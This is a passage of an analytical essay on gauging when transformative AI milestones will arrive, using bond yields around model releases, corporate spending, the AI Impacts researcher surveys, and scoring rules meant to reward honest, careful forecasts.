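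Another objection is that the people who get rich from AI may not be the ones who determine the interest rate on safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. Yet Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth at that point. Since both results follow from reasonable assumptions, we can't infer much from the level of interest rates until we know which assumptions hold.

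In the argument about extinction, a 10% chance of dying before the money is useful makes saving slightly less attractive, and the table includes only that slight effect. Critics doubt that people facing a possible catastrophe would stop saving, since their savings matter if they survive, but the argument doesn't require them to stop.

Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that medium-term real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth turned out to be faster. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. None of the countries studied has experienced AI-driven growth of 10% a year.

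Anyone who thinks long-term interest rates are too low can bet on a rise by selling long-term bonds short. They profit as soon as other investors change their minds, even if the AI hasn't arrived. But if other investors change their minds only after the boom has started, the profit comes when the trader needs it least, and if they do so only during a catastrophe, it comes too late to be of use. The incentive to correct this mistake is therefore weaker than for an ordinary one. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

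### Bond yields around AI model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so changes in rates when news about AI arrives may be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied these changes for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured yields (the annual returns investors get at current prices) on ordinary US Treasury bonds and on inflation-linked ones, known as TIPS.

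On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The interest-rate argument implies that yields should have risen if investors took the releases as signs of an approaching boom or catastrophe.

Other news also moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with what chance would produce. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each matching the number of real releases in each year. In the other, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

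They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a site where unpaid volunteers forecast events. The median forecast date for the arrival of "general artificial intelligence" moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The table shows the p-values for windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
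|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved further away | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls are concentrated around releases that seemed to be good news about the pace of progress. The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. The result held up after controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It didn't depend on any single release, but dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

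A more serious problem is that the windows around the releases overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period contained only about 760, so a typical day falls into more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it can fully separate them only if every release has the same effect. The yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. This may be partly because outside testers see some models before the public does, but METR received a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release.

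Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release, rose by about as much around the median open one, and hardly changed when he pooled the two. He found that the direction in which the Metaculus forecast had moved made no meaningful difference. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results stay similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which develop open-weight models, so the disagreement may depend on which releases a researcher includes. With so few events, I would not put much weight on either split.

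The falls in yields are harder to interpret than to detect. If the formula for the real rate is right and uncertainty hasn't changed, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme event (a catastrophe or an age of abundance). Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, with γ at 2, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points.

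The second total is hard to believe. The annual chance could fall by 2.93 percentage points only if it was at least 2.93% in 2022, which implies a chance of about 59% over thirty years. At almost the same time, Chow and colleagues were arguing that rates were too low for investors to believe the chance was anywhere near that high.

Comparing the two types of bond also suggests that extreme events are not the whole explanation. If money becomes worthless, a Treasury bond and a TIPS bond with the same maturity become worthless together, so a change in the chance of that happening should not change the ratio of their prices. But around the releases, the ratio rose at long maturities, possibly because investors expected less inflation.

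Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI:

- In Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people who determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.
- Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a boom whose gains go mainly to wealthy households. They save much of the money, which pushes interest rates down.
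- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer.

The evidence most directly tests the explanation based on government finances. If Treasury bonds had become safer, the cost of insuring them against default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost. They can't distinguish between the remaining explanations.

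None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise around the releases when the Metaculus forecast moved to a later date. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases may have been mildly good news. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 around the others.

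The study therefore gives some evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it doesn't show what they expect or when they expect it. In principle, a boom expected in fifteen years should affect the rates for years after that more than the rates for earlier years, but Treasury yields fell by similar amounts across maturities.

### Share prices and capital spending

The share prices of AI companies and their suppliers depend on expected profits as well as technology, so they measure expectations about milestones less directly than they seem to. Suppose reaching a milestone creates profits worth $1 trillion at that point, shared between the first company to reach it and its rivals. Suppose also that investors discount future profits at 8% a year. All three sets of beliefs below then add the same amount to one company's value.

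| Chance of the milestone | Years until arrival | Company's share of the profits | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 20% | $82 billion |
| 20% | 5 | 60% | $82 billion |
| 88% | 10 | 20% | $82 billion |

A rise in an AI company's share price could mean that investors think the milestone is more likely, expect it sooner, or expect the company to face less competition. Share prices may not rise at all, even when investors expect the milestone, if they think several companies will reach it together and undercut each other. Most of the benefit would then go to the companies' customers.

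Risk also makes share prices harder to interpret. Chen (2026) points out that technology shares are a partial hedge against losing a job to AI, because the shares would probably do well if that happened. People who fear that loss may therefore pay more for the shares than expected profits justify. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, which would lower share prices relative to expected profits. In Caballero's model, gains on AI shares increase saving and lower interest rates, which helps keep share prices high.

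Andrews and Farboodi also checked share prices around the 30 releases. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved unusually, apart from brief periods early in the window. Nvidia's shares should be among the most sensitive to AI news, since several of the AI developers use its chips. Investors may have expected the releases, or different effects on profits may have cancelled out, and share prices alone aren't enough to tell which.

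Capital spending reflects the beliefs of managers who commit their companies' money. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, use an economic model to combine data on spending by large US technology companies with industry forecasts. They conclude that the spending implies high expected growth in the whole economy, with much uncertainty.

But a company can spend heavily on a milestone it thinks is unlikely. If a $10 billion data centre would earn $60 billion if the milestone is reached and nothing otherwise, it is worth building at any probability above one in six. If the company would also lose $20 billion of existing business by staying out while a rival succeeded, the threshold falls to one in eight. An outsider who sees only the $10 billion can't separate the company's estimate of the probability from the size of the payoff or the fear of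 losing to a rival.

The spending is also better evidence of what companies expect in the next few years than of what they expect from distant milestones. Companies replace AI chips often, so their orders mainly reflect the demand they expect while the chips are in use, including demand for existing AI products. Data centres and power plants last longer, so spending on them is better evidence of long-run expectations, but companies can use them for other computing if the milestone never arrives.

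## Asking AI researchers when a milestone will be reached

Market prices provide little information about when a milestone will arrive, so one alternative is to ask AI researchers for a date. They know the technology, but few of them are experienced forecasters, and small changes in the wording of a question can move their answers by decades.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the best-known early surveys in 2012 and 2013. Many of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on the theory or prospects of AI. Müller and Bostrom asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

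AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, uses the same name for a much harder milestone. In its surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two milestones are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports AI Impacts' results under the older definition, as if the researchers had been asked about the easier milestone.

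### Whom AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all the questions were the same in the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The first two rounds covered researchers who had published at two large AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extended the list to five conferences and a journal for the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they contacted, compared with 738 people and 17% in 2022.

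AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

With so few replies, the results could mislead if people with unusual views were more likely to take part. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to reduce this risk in 2023 by writing to each researcher individually, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents and sending many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have left because they disliked the questions.

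The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who did their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and restoring the missing 8 percentage points would move the average date by only about 0.08 × 11 = 0.9 years.

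The choice of whom to invite may matter more. Leading AI companies publish less and less at these conferences, so AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. If academics also expect milestones to come later, the survey's dates are later than those the whole field would give. But people who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to become AI researchers, which would make the profession's dates earlier than those of other well-informed people.

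### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts asks about dates in two forms and randomly assigns each respondent to one. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimate the chance that the milestone will be reached within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled belief about the timing would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either form.

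AI Impacts also varies the milestone, asking some respondents about HLMI and others about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells both groups to consider whether automation is feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023 before any processing.

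| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 and 20 years | Chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% and 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% and 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The 50% point for HLMI is 20 years away when respondents give years and 40 when they give probabilities. After processing the answers, Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio, with 17 years for one form and 34 for the other. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the difference can't come from who saw each one. They may have taken the years named in the question as a hint about what was reasonable. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates, so AI Impacts weights the two equally.

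People who saw the same form also disagreed widely. Among those who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

### From three answers to a headline year

Each respondent gives only three points, and half the respondents give them in a different form from the other half. To combine the answers, AI Impacts first turns each person's points into a full curve.

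Suppose Clara says that HLMI has a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve often used for waiting times. The probability of arrival at around t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over time. A computer looks for the k and θ that make the squared gaps between Clara's probabilities and the curve's as small as possible. With k at about 1.6 and θ at about 15.6 years, the curve gives 9% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 89% within 50, which is close to what she said.

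Now add two more respondents. David's curve reaches 50% after 5 years, and Elena's reaches 50% only after 200 (both have k = 1).

| Years from now | Clara | David | Elena | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 75% | 3% | 34% | 23% |
| 20 | 50% | 94% | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 89% | 100% | 16% | 68% | 89% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 29% | 76% | 99% |

AI Impacts averages the researchers' probabilities, and its headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. People often call this the median forecast, but it isn't the date given by the median researcher.

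In the example, the mean and the median both reach 50% after 20 years, but the median reaches 80% after about 38 years, while the mean takes about 147 because Elena's doubts lower it. Adamczewski similarly found that using the median for the real answers made the combined forecast much more confident but left the 50% year almost unchanged.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be useless, because a few people wrote enormous numbers. Among those who gave a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Another method averages the log-odds, which gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. It would combine forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1%, whereas their ordinary mean is about 5%. But it fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

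The choice of curve hardly affects the combined forecast. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers implied 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

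A more serious limitation is that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. If Elena thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive, the fitted curve represents this as a 30% chance that it will arrive very late.

Adamczewski changed the headline date most by pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. His combined forecast reaches a 50% probability in 2073, compared with 2047 for HLMI alone. He pooled them because people mostly quote the earlier date. Of seven academic articles that cited either result, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. Pooling makes it harder to pick the convenient date, but 2073 is not an answer to either question. Reporting both dates side by side is more useful for recording what researchers expected.

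### Four rounds of answers

| Round | HLMI, 50% year | Years ahead | FAOL, 50% year | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts later changed the 2022 survey's date for HLMI to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning. The figures for 2024 are the ones Portfolio reported.

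A common criticism of AI forecasts is that they always place the milestone about 15 to 25 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* traces this claim to a limited set of past predictions. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the pattern, since the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024.

The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The change is unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for FAOL among people who gave years. Adding four venues in 2023 doesn't explain it either, since respondents from the original two conferences held similar views to the rest.

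Respondents' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than their forecasts for human-level AI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

The FAOL dates also make changes in opinion look larger than they are. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the mean probability of HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or nearly two percentage points a year. For FAOL, the same rise takes from 2051 to 2110, or about half a point a year. If respondents became five points more confident on average, the HLMI date would be about three years earlier and the FAOL date about ten years earlier.

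Respondents are also split on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, many of their curves are close to 0% and many others close to 100%. An average of 50% around that time comes from two groups of similar size, with few people in between.

### Why "every task" and "every occupation" give different dates

Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet in every survey round, researchers have put FAOL more than fifty years after HLMI.

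Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or bans. But the raw answers suggest that this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Among people who gave probabilities, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If disruption were the only reason for the gap, respondents would have to believe that it had a 65% chance (1 − 12.3/34.7) of stopping automation within 20 years. The same calculation for 10 years gives 67%, but the risk of disruption should be lower over 10 years than over 20.

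The questions asked before FAOL may have mattered more. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the respondents the same questions before HLMI.

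Some respondents may also have misread the question. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have estimated when machines would actually take over all jobs, although they were told to consider only feasibility. The commentator Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, similarly suggests that people may expect humans to keep AI out of at least one job. None of the sources has data that distinguishes between these explanations, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

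Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts reasonably treats this as evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample, but it also suggests that most respondents had no date in mind before they opened the survey and worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind. The survey also approached the subject in a third way, by asking how much of the distance to human level respondents' own area of AI had covered during their careers. The answers implied a median of 19 more years at the same pace, while direct questions in the same round gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

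The answers still contain information. If researchers had written down random numbers, their answers to identical questions wouldn't have shifted so clearly after 2022. Most of them apparently have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, but convert it into a date differently depending on the question. Changes between rounds are therefore better evidence than the dates themselves, for much the same reason that daily changes in interest rate futures are more reliable than their level. An analyst who says that researchers "expected HLMI in 2047" should also give the definition, the range of answers and the FAOL date.

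### Writing a question that someone can resolve

Better wording can ensure that people all answer the same question and that someone can later check their answers, though it can't give them beliefs they don't have. Suppose a researcher wants to know when "AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's job".

The question first needs an observable test, such as a demonstration of AI doing the task. AI Impacts instead calls a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. This sensibly separates what AI can do from what companies want to build, but if no lab tries, nobody can tell whether the milestone has been reached.

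A test also needs a required level of reliability and a cost limit. An AI that keeps one company's books correctly may fail with the next, and an AI that costs ten times as much as a bookkeeper isn't doing the job in the sense most people mean. Even with a pass mark, an AI may pass by luck, and this is more likely when several enter. Suppose the pass mark is at least 45 correct sets of accounts out of 50. An AI that gets each set right with a probability of 85% has a 22% chance of passing. If five such systems enter, and their results are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one passes. Requiring each system to pass a second time, with 50 new companies, cuts this to 22%.

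Respondents need to know who will decide whether the AI has passed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (October 2026) describes a small poll that shows the danger of leaving this open. The news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those researchers, 22.3% said that it already existed and 3.9% said that it was impossible, so they can't all have been using the same test.

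Researchers who are asked for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached can't answer if they think there is a 30% chance that it will never be reached. They have to skip the question or make up a very distant year. Asking for the chance that the milestone will be reached by fixed dates avoids this problem, and a separate question can cover the chance that it never will be.

The survey must also specify whether respondents should assume that no disruption, such as a war or a ban, will prevent the milestone. Answers under that assumption measure what respondents think of the technology, but nobody can check them if a disruption does intervene. If respondents allow for possible disruptions instead, they forecast the actual date. The two answers can differ a lot. For example, a respondent who sees a 50% chance of AI reaching the milestone by 2036 without disruption, and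 a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, should answer 0.8 × 50% = 40% when allowing for disruption. A survey designer who needs both answers can ask for the chance of disruption separately.

The vague question about bookkeepers might then become:

> Every January from 2028, the accounting institute named below will randomly select 50 companies with fewer than 20 employees from a pool of volunteers. AI systems and human bookkeepers will each prepare the companies' accounts for the previous quarter from the same bank statements, invoices and receipts. Nobody may correct an AI system's work. Three examiners appointed by the institute will check the accounts without knowing who prepared them. An AI system passes if the examiners accept at least 45 of its 50 sets without a significant correction, and if its total cost, including computing and supervision, is no higher than the bookkeepers'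 median fee. It must then pass a second test with 50 new companies within three months. If the institute stops running the test, the substitute named below will run it under the same rules. What is the chance that an AI system will have passed both tests by the end of 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046? What is the chance that none ever will? Include the effects of wars, laws and any other disruption in your answers.

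The researcher should try the test on human bookkeepers before setting the pass mark. If the examiners accept only 42 of 50 sets of accounts prepared by people, a pass mark of 45 is stricter than "a bookkeeper's job" implies.

Running such a test costs money every year, so it is cheaper to use a measurement that somebody already publishes. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median expert answered 2030. This question has a clear test, a reliability level and an outside judge, but it depends on METR continuing to publish and on its tasks staying hard enough. The evidence can also change during a survey. METR added a much stronger model to its results near the end of this one, so early and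 late respondents may have had different information.

Even a well-written question may measure something narrower than the researcher wants to know. HLMI covers every task people do, so no practical test could confirm it, while an AI that passes the bookkeeping test might be useless at surgery. Researchers can connect the two by asking each respondent for the chance of HLMI by 2046 twice, once assuming that an AI passes the bookkeeping test by 2031 and once assuming that none does. If the answers are 60% and 30%, the respondent considers the test result strong evidence about HLMI. Answers of 41% and 40% mean the respondent thinks the result reveals almost nothing about HLMI, so the researcher needs a different test.

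## Rewarding care and accuracy when the outcome is years away

Traders lose money when they are careless, but survey respondents usually lose nothing. A researcher can restore some of the incentive to be careful by paying respondents according to how well their probabilities match what happens. The payment formula matters because some reward people for stating a probability they don't believe.

Suppose a forecaster believes a milestone has a 30% chance of happening by a given date. The researcher counts the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and deducts pay in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome. If the forecaster states a probability p, her expected deduction is proportional to 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is smallest when p is 0, so she maximizes her expected pay by calling the milestone impossible.

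### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if p = q. Her expected score is therefore best when she states what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), is also proper. The table shows the scores the forecaster can expect if she believes the probability is 30%.

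| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a researcher pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), a forecaster who believes a milestone has a 30% chance of being reached earns $79 on average by reporting 30% and $75 by reporting 10%. But 70% of the time the lower forecast earns more, $99 against $91, so honest reporting is the better choice only for someone who cares about the average payment. A prize for the best few forecasters undermines the incentive to report honestly, because contestants may take extreme positions to stand out.

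### Why a long wait breaks the incentive

If participants are paid in thirty years and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the $4 penalty for shading an answer is worth $1.23 today. Few people will spend an afternoon researching their answer for that amount, even if they trust the researcher to pay.

The outcome can also determine whether the forecaster can be paid at all. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks a forecaster for the probability of its own bankruptcy. The firm can pay her only if it survives. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected loss under a quadratic scoring rule is (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever she believes. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem. For both distant and catastrophic events, the researcher has to reward something observable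 now.

### Paying people to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, the researcher splits skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if everyone expects the others to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to predict them is to do the same.

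Other outcomes are possible too. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do careful work and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all write 0. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer is the only stable one if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

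Forecasters also have to believe that the other group is unbiased. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If she cares only about the money, she reports 10%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake, and one who weighs money and truth equally would report 20%.

A similar problem arises when she has evidence that the other group probably lacks, because using it moves her forecast away from their median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who search in the same places don't have independent chances.

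To test the method, they randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups in June 2021. Everyone forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people picked for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The control group's prizes were awarded at random. The table gives the median participant's error relative to the control group's mean error, in standard deviations.

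| What the prizes rewarded | Median error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 |

The group paid for accuracy and the reciprocal-scoring group did about equally well (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal-scoring group did better than the random-draw group (p = 0.001). A second measure favoured the group paid for accuracy (p = 0.03), but it is a poor measure because it rewards overconfidence. It added up the squared distances between the outcome and five percentiles of each forecast, so a forecaster did best by giving the same number for all five.

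The experiment supports reciprocal scoring less strongly for distant questions. As Lehmann points out, participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel, not each other's. The superforecasters on that panel were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within weeks, so they had a reason to predict what would actually happen. Two groups forecasting AI in 2050 would be rewarded only for predicting each other's forecasts.

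A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their joint median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised anyone who forecast the actual number. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The teams could draw on the same published models and news, so their agreement did not rule out a shared error.

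Paying people to predict others can also distort the record of what they believe. Of the 19 participants who completed a follow-up survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%. A researcher who wants to know what a group expected should ask for each person's own belief separately from the forecast that determines their pay.

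### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Each answer then gets a score:

ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Suppose ten researchers say whether AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's job by 2031. Four say yes, and each predicts that 50% of the ten will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

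| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 28.9% | +0.33 |
| No | 60% | 66.3% | −0.10 |

"Yes" earns more although most people said no. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is "yes" expects about half the group to agree with her, and expects those who believe "no" to predict a smaller share. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, so she expects a higher reward for giving that answer. The same reasoning applies to someone who believes the answer is "no".

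The proof assumes that the sample is large and that everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) concede that no real survey is likely to meet these assumptions. They tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones, even when they could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

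In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) paid nearly 4,000 people a cent for every coin flip they reported as heads. Honest reports would be about 50% tails, but tails made up only 43% of reports in the control group and 47% under the truth serum. In a similar test with dice, showing people their scores was not significantly better than telling them that an algorithm would detect lies. The improvement may therefore come from the warning rather than the scoring formula.

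Later tests have been less favourable. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, gave 877 people statements that are embarrassing to agree with. The truth serum reduced agreement, although the researchers had expected agreement to increase. They also report that Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier positive result.

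All these experiments were about things respondents already knew, such as how a coin had landed. Researchers who are asked about a distant AI milestone have little reason to lie, but many have never thought about when it might be reached. The truth serum might encourage them to think harder, but it rewards any answer that is more common than people predicted, including a sincere mistake.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and advises against using them yet because the evidence is sparse and weak. Most are too complicated for respondents to see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive can't change what they do.

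### Short-term questions as stand-ins

A researcher can also score people on questions that resolve soon and use the results to judge their long-term forecasts. This assumes that people who are right about next year are more likely to be right about 2046, or that the short-term outcome is evidence about the distant one.

The Brier score can measure how strong that evidence is. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a respondent gave HLMI a 60% chance by 2046 if an AI passed the test by 2031 and 30% if none did. Suppose she thinks the chance of a pass is one in three. Her overall probability of HLMI is then 40%, with an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Once she knows the test result, it is on average

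1/3 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 2/3 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.22

Learning the result would move her probability from 40% to either 60% or 30%, but it would reduce her expected error by only about 8%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose using reciprocal scoring to find informative short-term questions, but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to horizons of one to five years.

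Cognitive tests can help select forecasters without even a short wait for outcomes. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), 1,194 people took cognitive tests and answered 36 forecasting questions. The researchers could score the tests immediately because they had already estimated the items' difficulty from an earlier group. However, such tests don't give anyone a reason to work hard on a particular forecast.

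Any of these proxies can fail when the distant outcome depends on something that near-term questions don't test. A forecaster who extrapolates trends well may score well on one-year questions and still miss the break in the trend that determines when the milestone arrives.

### Letting experts revise their answers

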